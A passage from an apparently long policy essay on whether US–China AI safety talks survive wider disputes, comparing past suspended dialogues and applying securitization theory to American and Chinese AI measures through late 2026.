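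These channels have stayed open through bad periods. Experts and former officials met in Beijing for a dialogue on the digital economy at the end of October 2025, while the two governments were settling their dispute over rare earths and export blacklists. They discussed semiconductors and AI together, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026, with AI among its subjects. Governments have little reason to stop Track II meetings, partly because nobody at them can commit a government. Such meetings can preserve contacts and a shared vocabulary for later official talks, but they can't replace a channel for reporting an AI incident.

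### Talks that broke down

In September 2021 John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, went to Tianjin to discuss emissions. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him by video link that Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. Beijing did not act on the warning for almost a year, and the two countries issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow that November.

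Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Three days after she landed, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate and narcotics. Her visit had nothing to do with carbon emissions, so the linkage was purely tactical.

China stopped all these talks on the same day for the same reason, but the military talks, which were closest to the quarrel over Taiwan, took longest to resume. In Bali in November 2022, a little over three months after the suspension, Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks, although Kerry didn't return to Beijing until the following July. Cooperation on narcotics didn't resume until the leaders met near San Francisco in November 2023. Washington, which wanted Chinese help against fentanyl, lifted export restrictions on a Chinese police forensics institute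 at the same time. Talks between defence officials resumed in January 2024 and those on safety at sea in April.

| Talks | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China climate | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Official talks | About 3 months |
| US–China narcotics | The same visit | Official cooperation | About 15 months |
| US–China defence policy and safety at sea | The same visit | Scheduled talks | About 17 and 20 months |
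| US–China arms control | US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | The next round | No further round before Biden left office |
| New START | Western support for Ukraine, February 2023 | Inspections, data exchange and treaty meetings | Until the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| US–Soviet incidents at sea | Killing of a US officer, 1985 | One annual meeting | Some months |

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms control talks in nearly five years. In July 2024, before a date had been set for a second round, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that it would not discuss one for the time being, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension did not stop Xi from joining Biden four months later in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

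The 2010 New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and let each country inspect the other's bases. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The pandemic had already halted inspections in 2020. Putin's decision ended the prospect of resuming them and stopped regular exchanges of data, though Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits on numbers. Unlike Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and climate policy, the war and the inspections had a real connection. Putin accused the West of helping Ukraine attack the bomber bases that American inspectors wanted to visit.

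Russia kept the treaty's limits, which restrained both arsenals, and dropped the inspections, from which it gained less. Washington probably learned more from the inspections than Moscow did, because much more about American forces is public.

### The navies that kept meeting

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at sea. The destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in May 1967. Five years later, at the Moscow summit that produced the missile agreements, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. It also required the two navies to meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

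The agreement soon faced a serious test in October 1973, when both fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. The annual meetings also continued after the invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985 a Soviet sentry killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer on an observation mission in East Germany, but the navies still held that year's meeting, though months late. The agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

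In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), Sean Lynn-Jones credited the success of the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement partly to the navies' professionalism and the lack of publicity. Naval officers ran the agreement and could raise dangerous manoeuvres with each other without either government admitting fault in public. Cheating was easy to detect because both sides witnessed every incident.

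Copying this design may not be enough for the AI talks, because the United States and China have already tried something similar. Their 1998 maritime consultation agreement also provides for regular meetings between officers about safety at sea. China failed to attend a session in December 2020 after a dispute over the agenda, and in August 2022 it cancelled the meetings altogether.

The difference probably lies in what each navy gains. By 1972 the Soviet fleet sailed all over the world, so either side could have a collision almost anywhere. American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China's coast, where Beijing would prefer the Americans not to be. Chinese officials have objected that safety rules make it easier for the Americans to keep coming. Separate officials and a fixed calendar can therefore protect talks that both sides want, but they don't give a reluctant government a reason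 to take part.

The same reasoning may apply to an AI incident channel. If American and Chinese models are about equally likely to cause an accident abroad, both governments need the channel, as the American and Soviet navies both needed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972. If Beijing believes the channel mainly helps Washington monitor Chinese laboratories, it will have the same objection it has at sea. The comparison rests on few cases, though, and that agreement had several advantages at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Talks that survive a crisis also attract less attention than talks that collapse, which makes compartmentalization look rarer than it is.

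### Suspension as a weapon

Suppose Beijing wants to punish Washington over Taiwan. With invented numbers, China would lose 1 point and the United States 4 if Beijing suspended climate talks, while China would lose 3 and the United States 6 if Beijing imposed new export restrictions. Suspending the talks is the more efficient punishment because it does 4 points of damage for each point China loses, while the restrictions do only 2. If the talks were worth 2 points to each side, suspending them would do only 1 point of damage per point lost, and Beijing would do better to restrict exports. The government that values talks less can therefore suspend them to punish the other side while losing relatively little itself.

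China's choices in 2022 largely fit this. Beijing suspended cooperation on climate and fentanyl, which American officials had been pressing for. Washington later lifted restrictions on the forensics institute, which gave Beijing some reason to think that suspending cooperation can win concessions.

Governments other than China's also follow this pattern, even when they are the more interested side. Carter shelved SALT II even though his administration had spent more than two years negotiating it. Governments also suspend talks because continuing would look weak at home, or because no other response seems proportionate. Beijing can answer an American export restriction with one of its own, but it has difficulty responding in kind to arms sales and visits to Taiwan.

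It isn't clear which side would lose less by suspending the AI talks. Chinese officials treated the dialogue as a major result of the September summit, so Beijing would have a lot to lose by suspending it. Washington proposed the warning system, but Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails. If the White House loses interest, it may be more tempted than Beijing to call off a session.

### The test of November 2026

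On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the AI dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

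Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Until then, these companies could legally rent time on Nvidia's top chips in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and other foreign countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The new rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington sees a high risk of smuggling through those countries.

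EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. For some kinds of data-centre access, the rule sets a threshold of 12 million units on the US export rules' scale of computing power, which roughly 750 Nvidia H200 chips would reach. Training a leading model takes many times that number of chips.

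Beijing answered the next day. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultation, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The Foreign Ministry's criticism was just as harsh, and the headline of Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes its spokesman. Neither ministry's reported statement threatened the AI dialogue.

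Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit that Xi was hosting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report mentions neither chips nor the dialogue itself, but it says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", their term for the relationship as a whole.

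Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI being the administration's name for AI. The American side, at least, compartmentalized the issue. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. In the same interview, reported by AsiaOne, he welcomed the new limits on remote access and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

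In Lima in 2024, the presidents promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons, and prudence in developing military AI. The new understanding goes further, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations, and the second wording would leave out a great deal. The Chinese account doesn't mention military use. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it. Until both governments publish the same wording, it is safest to treat the understanding as a US claim about what China accepted.

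Even a clear text would leave open what counts as human involvement. In October, CCTV News highlighted a CNN report about an American patrol that was preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked at the last moment and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Humans were involved throughout, and still would have been if the patrol had boarded the ship.

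### The missing session and the missing countermeasures

The dialogue session promised for November probably did not take place, at least as a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentioned a session, and neither government seems to have announced one by early December. The governments may consider the promise kept, since Bessent had presented the summit as a step in the dialogue. If so, the talks continued despite the chip dispute, but only at the leaders' level, without the meeting of specialists that technical work would require.

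The status of the incident channel is also unclear. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that he understood the channel was already running. Five weeks later, Bessent spoke of an agreement to establish one. According to EconoTimes, neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Brookings' announcement of a 23 November discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), treats both the dialogue and the channel as works in progress.

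Beijing seems not to have announced any specific countermeasure against the chip rule by early December, though it had acted more quickly in other disputes. In August 2026, after new measures by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security, China tightened export controls on drone parts, opened a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, and put six American organizations on a countermeasures list. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as calling this response moderate.

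The two presidents agreed on the AI dialogue seven weeks after those August measures. China had answered American restrictions on business with its own, but it did not disrupt the planned AI talks. In August 2022, by contrast, it suspended talks that had nothing to do with the dispute. However, the triggers also differed, since neither episode in 2026 concerned Taiwan, which set off two of the breakdowns described above. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan.

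The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The American hosts seem to have planned for the meeting early. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington had cut down the rest of the summit's agenda. Neither government has announced an AI session there, and AI will again have to share the leaders' time with trade.

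### Why the talks continued

Rapport between Trump and Xi is unlikely to be the main reason the AI talks survived, though good relations between leaders can help, especially when talks depend on them as much as these do. Trump offered this explanation himself in Shenzhen, telling Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a hug at the airport and Xi's unusual decision to meet the plane in person. But the same two men were in charge a year earlier, in October 2025, and their rapport didn't protect the relationship when China's controls on rare earths led Trump to threaten to cancel a meeting with Xi.

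The talks also demand little of either government. So far neither has had to change a law, open a laboratory or hold back a model, so ending the talks would spare them little. The talks may even be useful to governments with no interest in an accord. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing could also use them to learn about American AI. If the talks continue because they demand so little, they will become more fragile as they become more ambitious. A demand to inspect a Chinese laboratory, for example, would give Beijing a reason to leave, because leaving would let it avoid the inspection.

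Another possibility is that each government now fears what the other could do if relations broke down. A contributor to the Stanford University forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (DigiChina) sees the May summit as the start of building institutions to manage mutual vulnerabilities. China can withhold rare earths and the United States can withhold chips, so both have reason to contain disputes. This would account for the restraint in August and November 2026. It also suggests that the talks depend on that balance. If American companies found other sources of rare earths, or Chinese companies no longer needed foreign chips, one side would have less to fear from a wider dispute.

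The timing of the truce may matter most in the short run. China would have had to retaliate three and a half weeks before a summit at which it hopes to get tariff cuts, and Trump, whose party had just lost the midterm elections, wanted China to buy more American farm goods. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington to strain the relationship. On this explanation, the AI talks survived because both governments were protecting a trade deal. If so, the talks were linked to trade all along, and the link happened to help them.

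The talks required little of either government, and that, together with the approaching truce deadline, explains the November events better than any deliberate policy of separation, although Bessent did express such a policy. These explanations imply different outcomes if the truce lapsed in January 2027. Talks that had survived only because of the tariff negotiations would be in danger, but they could continue if both governments valued them for themselves or found them easy to maintain. It would be even harder for the talks to survive a new quarrel over Taiwan, because Beijing has repeatedly responded to such quarrels by suspending talks on other subjects.

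## Securitization: how AI became a national security matter in both countries

The US Commerce Department cited national security when it restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. Beijing replied that Washington was using the term too broadly. The label matters because it can change what a government can do. Officials who treat AI as an ordinary commercial matter have to consult companies, follow trade rules and weigh costs. If they can persuade others that the country's survival is at stake, they can often skip these steps.

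### How an issue becomes a security matter

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), described "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, like making a promise or naming a ship. A leader who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver drew partly on the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which could justify suppressing political change by declaring that it endangered the state.

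Three years later Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a fuller framework in their book *Security*. It has five main parts:

- A speaker, whom they call the securitizing actor, usually a political leader or senior official.
- A referent object, which the speaker says is in danger and needs protection. It is usually the nation, though it can be as large as humanity.
- An existential threat, meaning one that could end the referent object's existence or independence.
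- An audience that can accept or reject the claim.
- Exceptional measures. E-IR's *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes the book's phrase for them: "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind".

The claim is only a securitizing move until the audience accepts it. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, gives an example of a successful one. After the Islamic State attacks on Paris in November 2015, President François Hollande said that France was at war with an army of jihadists and that the group had to be destroyed. He announced border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces controversial new powers. Within a week, Parliament extended the emergency by a huge majority.

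The framework also places issues on a scale. The public doesn't debate a non-politicized issue. A politicized issue is on the agenda, and governments handle it with ordinary laws and budgets. A securitized issue has moved beyond ordinary politics. AI moved along the scale quickly. Before 2017 hardly any government had a national AI strategy, but by 2023 legislatures in many countries were debating AI laws.

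To securitize a danger is to claim that it must come before everything else and that the usual rules can't be allowed to get in the way. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, but governments deal with them through ordinary measures such as speed limits and seat belts. Scholars who use the theory need not doubt that a securitized danger is real. As E-IR points out, someone who argues that French leaders securitized the Islamic State does not deny that it carried out attacks. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 was also real. Officials could respond to it with a technical standard or with emergency powers, and only the emergency powers would involve securitization.

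### Audiences, circumstances and routine

The audience is probably the weakest part of the original framework. According to the review article *'Securitization' revisited*, the 1998 book gives few clues about how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. Different audiences may also disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Prime Minister Tony Blair won a vote in Parliament without winning over the British public. The vote was enough to go to war, so Parliament was the audience that mattered most.

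Thierry Balzacq, one of the framework's main critics, gives more weight to audience and context. Balzacq argues that a security claim works when it fits what listeners have learned from experience and what they see around them, and that the setting makes some speakers more convincing than others. For example, an American warning about Chinese AI was easier to believe after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones.

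Other critics, often known as the Paris School, study the daily work of security professionals more than speeches. Balzacq and colleagues (2010) wrote that speech acts "are not sufficient to understand how security operates". Police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts can make something a security matter by entering it in their databases and applying their usual procedures. Didier Bigo described how such professionals came to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one problem. Basaran found that governments often use ordinary laws to create seemingly exceptional places, such as the waiting zones where airports hold some arriving travellers. The review article concludes from this work that security policy doesn't always involve emergency measures.

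McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, similarly objects that the framework considers only the speech of dominant actors, only the moment when they intervene, and only claims about threats. Vuori defends the speech-act approach and argues that it can take context into account without becoming a study of social causes.

The Paris School's point applies well to AI chips. Congress gave the government lasting peacetime powers over exports in 1949, and a permanent office in the Commerce Department now issues the licences. Once that office began controlling AI chips, officials could block sales to China without declaring an emergency. Researchers who looked only for dramatic speeches and emergency decrees would miss much of this.

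A workable test for securitization is whether a government set aside a rule or freedom and gave a grave threat to the nation as its reason. Some measures pass this test even though the officials who carry them out see them as routine.

### Managing a risk or defeating an enemy

Governments can also take a danger seriously without identifying an enemy. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) uses climate policy to distinguish securitization, in which a government tries to defeat or keep out a direct cause of harm, from riskification, in which it tries to manage the conditions that make harm possible over the long term.

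Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, apply a similar distinction to AI, with ordinary politics as a third possibility. Suppose officials learn that a new model could help people break into banks:

| | How officials describe the problem | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Securitization | An enemy will use such models against the country | Deny the enemy chips, ban its products, act in secret |
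| Riskification | Such models make break-ins more likely | Require tests, incident reports and safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | Such models have costs and benefits | Weigh the banks' losses against the cost of new rules |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle row "risk-based securitization", whereas Corry treats riskification as a separate process from securitization. Corry's usage is clearer for comparing the United States and China, because a testing requirement doesn't need an enemy or a suspension of the rules.

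The source of a danger also affects how readily a state treats it as a security matter. Wæver noted that the field of security developed around contests in which one state tries to impose its will on another, and that environmental damage fits this pattern poorly because it is generally unintentional. AI accidents and loss of control fit poorly for the same reason, since no foreign government wants them to happen. Chinese companies' copying of American models fits much better. This suggests that Washington would securitize competition with China more readily than accidents, and its measures since 2022 mostly support this.

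### Two ways of talking about AI in Washington

In a study published in a Colombian journal, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 speech acts, consisting of documents, statements and articles from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often codes appeared together.

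The government texts discussed AI in two ways. One named an adversary, stressed urgency and discussed military uses, while the other described diffuse future dangers and proposed regulation and monitoring. Across the collection, "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Risk" appeared with "regulation" 66 times and with "militarization" 27 times. Two of the 25 texts used neither approach, including a 2024 State Department text on AI and sustainable development.

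The contrast is clearest between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. The report mentions China 696 times. The other figures are shares of all the coded passages in each document.

| Code | Commission report, 2019 | Biden's order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
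| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this difference reflects the institutions' different jobs. They also consider whether it reflects the party in power, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive. Biden's record is a reason to doubt the partisan explanation, because it suggests that the same government can securitize AI abroad while riskifying it at home. His administration imposed sweeping chip controls on China a year before he signed an order that described AI mostly in terms of risks.

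The study also limited its government texts to those that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the results can't show how common such talk is in American AI policy generally. The press sample came only from CNN and *The New York Times*. Because the study examined only language, it can't show whether an agency that talked about adversaries went on to take exceptional measures.

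Security arguments can also lead to fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that a patchwork of state laws could undermine national security.

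This case is odd for securitization theory, which usually expects leaders to invoke survival to gain powers. Here companies and politicians invoke it to stop the government from using powers it already has. Cruz's statement was at most a securitizing move. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that year. Supporters justified the ban by the race with China, but Congress did not enact it, so the audience was not convinced on this point.

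### Five American measures

The chip controls of October 2022 are the clearest early case of securitization. The Commerce Department required licences for selling the most advanced AI chips to anyone in China and generally refused them. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The stated reason was that China would use the technology for military modernization and weapons of mass destruction. Many earlier controls had covered particular companies or military buyers, but these covered ordinary commercial customers throughout China. They took effect within two weeks, before the public comment period ended. Members of both parties in Congress supported them, and the Netherlands and Japan later adopted similar restrictions on equipment.

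The status of the controls has since become less clear because Washington bargained with some of them in 2025 and now licenses the H200 for a share of the revenue. Governments don't normally sell exemptions from measures they consider vital to national survival. Washington had partly desecuritized the H200, in practice if not in words, before it tightened other controls that November.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Beijing makes a similar complaint about American trade policy. But Lutnick also added foreign adversaries to the centre's work, telling it to assess foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and other security risks, and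 to study the use of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. The renaming was still ordinary administration. It forced no company to do anything, because testing by the centre remained voluntary.

The US government went much further in June 2026. That month a presidential order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to developers' best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. These facts come from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

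This meets the test for exceptional measures more clearly than anything else Washington has done to an American AI developer's products. Officials used a law about foreign sales to take products away from a domestic company's customers, in the same month that the president had disclaimed licensing. A year earlier, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had argued that making developers report their training and test results is normal politics, as in the drug and aviation industries, whereas government control over every system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Forcing a company to withdraw its models is a step toward such control. However, the measure lasted less than three weeks, and it is unclear which audience accepted it other than the company, which had little choice. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about how its testing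 arrangement worked.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, although American developers restrict it in their terms of service. The agencies made a securitizing move by presenting what might have been a contract dispute as a matter of national security. In the advisory they asked companies to be on guard but did not suspend any rule.

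In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. Any government may choose its suppliers, and the United States had already removed Russian antivirus software and the Chinese-owned app TikTok from official devices. The order discriminates by nationality and rests on a security claim, but private companies and citizens can still use Chinese models. It is best seen as the kind of routine security practice that the Paris School studies. A ban on private use would be a much stronger case of securitization.

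### China's broad idea of security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official can use it for a data leak, a riot, an invasion or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. English-speaking readers may therefore see a claim about national security where the writer meant only that a product should work properly, or the reverse.

Chinese policy broadens the meaning of *anquan* further. In 2014 Xi Jinping introduced a "holistic" view of national security that initially covered 11 areas, including politics, culture, the economy and technology. Official accounts later extended the list to about 20, including AI. Wæver warned that the concept of security becomes empty if it covers everything desirable. He also noticed that Eastern European governments during the Cold War held a broader idea of security than Western ones because they feared unrest from below.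 China's rules on what chatbots may say probably owe something to the same fear. Because *anquan* covers so much, its appearance in a Chinese document is poor evidence that anyone has securitized AI.

Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argues that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, researchers and the public. The message was persuasive because of China's historical anxiety about falling behind in technology, the Communist Party's concern for its own rule, and the rivalry with other great powers. Zeng also warns that the emphasis on security could turn Chinese AI development inward and so undermine its own goals.

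This suggests that the audience in a one-party state is the people whose cooperation leaders need. Chinese leaders can act without winning a vote, but they need provincial officials to fund data centres and companies to buy Chinese processors. The "exceptional measure" may then be an unusual effort to build something, backed by public money and political pressure. That stretches the 1998 framework, which treated exceptional measures mainly as the breaking of rules.

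Xi has described AI as both a strategic priority and a source of risk. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called for mastering advanced chips and basic software, and spoke of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". In Abiri's reading, such remarks present AI as a contest for national survival. Xi's wording is milder, since a technology can be strategic without the nation's existence depending on it. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, came closer to naming an enemy in July 2023, when he accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' development.

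### Chinese rules and an unpublished one

China's 2023 rules for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, are ordinary regulation despite their frequent references to *anquan*. Providers have to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Regulators softened the draft rules, dropping a general requirement for advance approval and an unrealistic requirement that all model output be true. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If so, rivalry with the United States led Beijing to regulate its developers less strictly, much as Cruz wanted Washington to do.

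The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 are harder to classify. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad but not to offer it to foreigners through a website or app. Technology already made public in open-source releases or papers would be exempt. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

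The draft looks more like regulation than an emergency measure. China has restricted technology exports through published lists for decades, and the draft has many exceptions and doesn't name an enemy. More unusually, it already restricts trade, because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The final rules could also be stricter in practice, depending on how often officials refuse permission.

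Beijing's unannounced refusal to let in most of the licensed H200 chips may be a better Chinese example of an exceptional measure. Officials used private guidance to override ordinary commercial decisions, apparently because they feared depending on an adversary for something vital.

The original theory fits this case poorly, since there was no public speech and no obvious audience. The Paris School's approach would fit better, because officials acted by withholding approvals. If some of the delay was a bargaining tactic, security explains only part of it. Still, China's published AI rules show much riskification and little securitization, so anyone who judges China by those rules alone will miss how Beijing handles American chips.

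### Do the two governments mean the same thing by safety?

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared how official texts from the United States, China and the European Union use words such as "safety" and "risk". They collected laws, orders and strategy documents from 2023 to 2025 and used a computer to record which terms occurred within 15 words of each other. They then drew a network for each government, linking terms that tended to appear together.

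Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. American texts treat AI as a system that should perform reliably, Chinese texts as infrastructure that the state must keep stable, and European texts as a product that needs certification. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments can't overcome it.

Their figures for "safety" and *anquan* support only part of this. In the table, connectedness is the share of other terms in the network that the word is linked to. The bridging score reflects how often the word lies on the shortest path between two others. The closest neighbour is the term that appears near the word most often relative to chance, with the association scored from −1 to 1.

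| | US "safety" | Chinese *anquan* | EU "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the word occurs | 26 | 196 | 154 |
| Connectedness | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Bridging score | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.093 |
| Closest neighbour | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) | Health (0.517) |

Guo and Zhang describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that joins technical matters to political ones. It is the most connected term in the Chinese network, while "safety" ranks much lower in the American one. But *anquan* is no better connected than "safety" is in the other two networks, and its bridging score is almost the same as that of "safety" in the American network.

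The finding about American texts is especially fragile. A word that occurs once appears in 15 of the overlapping 15-word stretches the computer examined. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15, so the claim that Americans understand safety as robustness seems to depend on a single mention. "Reliability", the next closest neighbour, also appears in 15. The link between *anquan* and stability is based on at least nine mentions, which is better but still not many.

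The choice of texts matters even more. Guo and Zhang name only one American document, Biden's 2023 order, and give no full list. None of the most prominent terms in the American network refers to exports, chips, China or adversaries. This suggests that export controls, Washington's most important AI measure towards China, played little or no part in the analysis. Including texts on them would probably have made the United States look less like a country that leaves AI to markets and technical standards.

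Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do, and that their results describe only a short period. They don't rule out that Washington and Beijing mean different things by safety, which the double meaning of *anquan* makes likely anyway. But in their lists, the words closest to *anquan* include "evaluation" and "grading", and those closest to the American "safety" include "risk mitigation" and "auditor". Both governments seem to associate safety with checking what a system can do.

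### Beijing's complaint about "overstretching"

On 20 October, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the ban on Chinese AI in American agencies "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The ministry also objected to recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, and asked Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue. On 17 November, Xinhua reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman had also said the United States had "repeatedly overstretched" national security and interfered with normal trade between China and other countries.

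In the language of securitization theory, Beijing is calling for desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary politics and bargaining. It wants Washington to treat Chinese AI companies as businesses and chips as goods. Wæver generally favoured desecuritization, which he summed up as "less security, more politics". He also argued that it requires people to stop treating the issue as a security problem, and that talking about security in a different way isn't enough.

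Beijing has not gone that far itself. In the same statement, the Commerce Ministry said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and threatened "all necessary measures" to defend its companies. Four days earlier, the ministry had proposed its own controls on AI exports. Beijing's complaint is therefore mostly about American security claims, and China would benefit commercially if Washington dropped them. The complaint could still be right, since any ban on Chinese software in a tax office or a parks department needs some evidence that the software is a danger there.

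Wæver's main example of successful desecuritization was the détente between Eastern and Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, which he described as negotiated. West German leaders such as Willy Brandt accepted the existing order in the East so that communist governments would feel less threatened and have fewer excuses for treating contact with the West as subversion. They did not expect those governments to give up the idea of security. The two sides argued case by case over which contacts counted as normal and which as interference.

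Washington and Beijing have begun to do something similar for trade. Because their Board of Trade covers only nonsensitive goods, the two have to agree on what is not a security matter. For AI, they could start with older chips or ordinary office software. Frontier models and the chips used to train them would be among the last things either side agreed to treat as nonsensitive.

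## Securing humanity rather than the nation

Some scholars who fear advanced AI want governments to keep treating it as a threat to survival, but to humanity's rather than the nation's. If AI threatens everyone, the United States and China have a reason to restrain it together, whereas a government that thinks only of its own nation will mainly fear that the other country will get ahead.

### Threats larger than a state

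Macrosecuritization is securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) to fill a gap in their own theory. They had concentrated on states and similar groups, which can easily present one another as threats. Someone who claims to protect the whole world has more trouble finding an audience.

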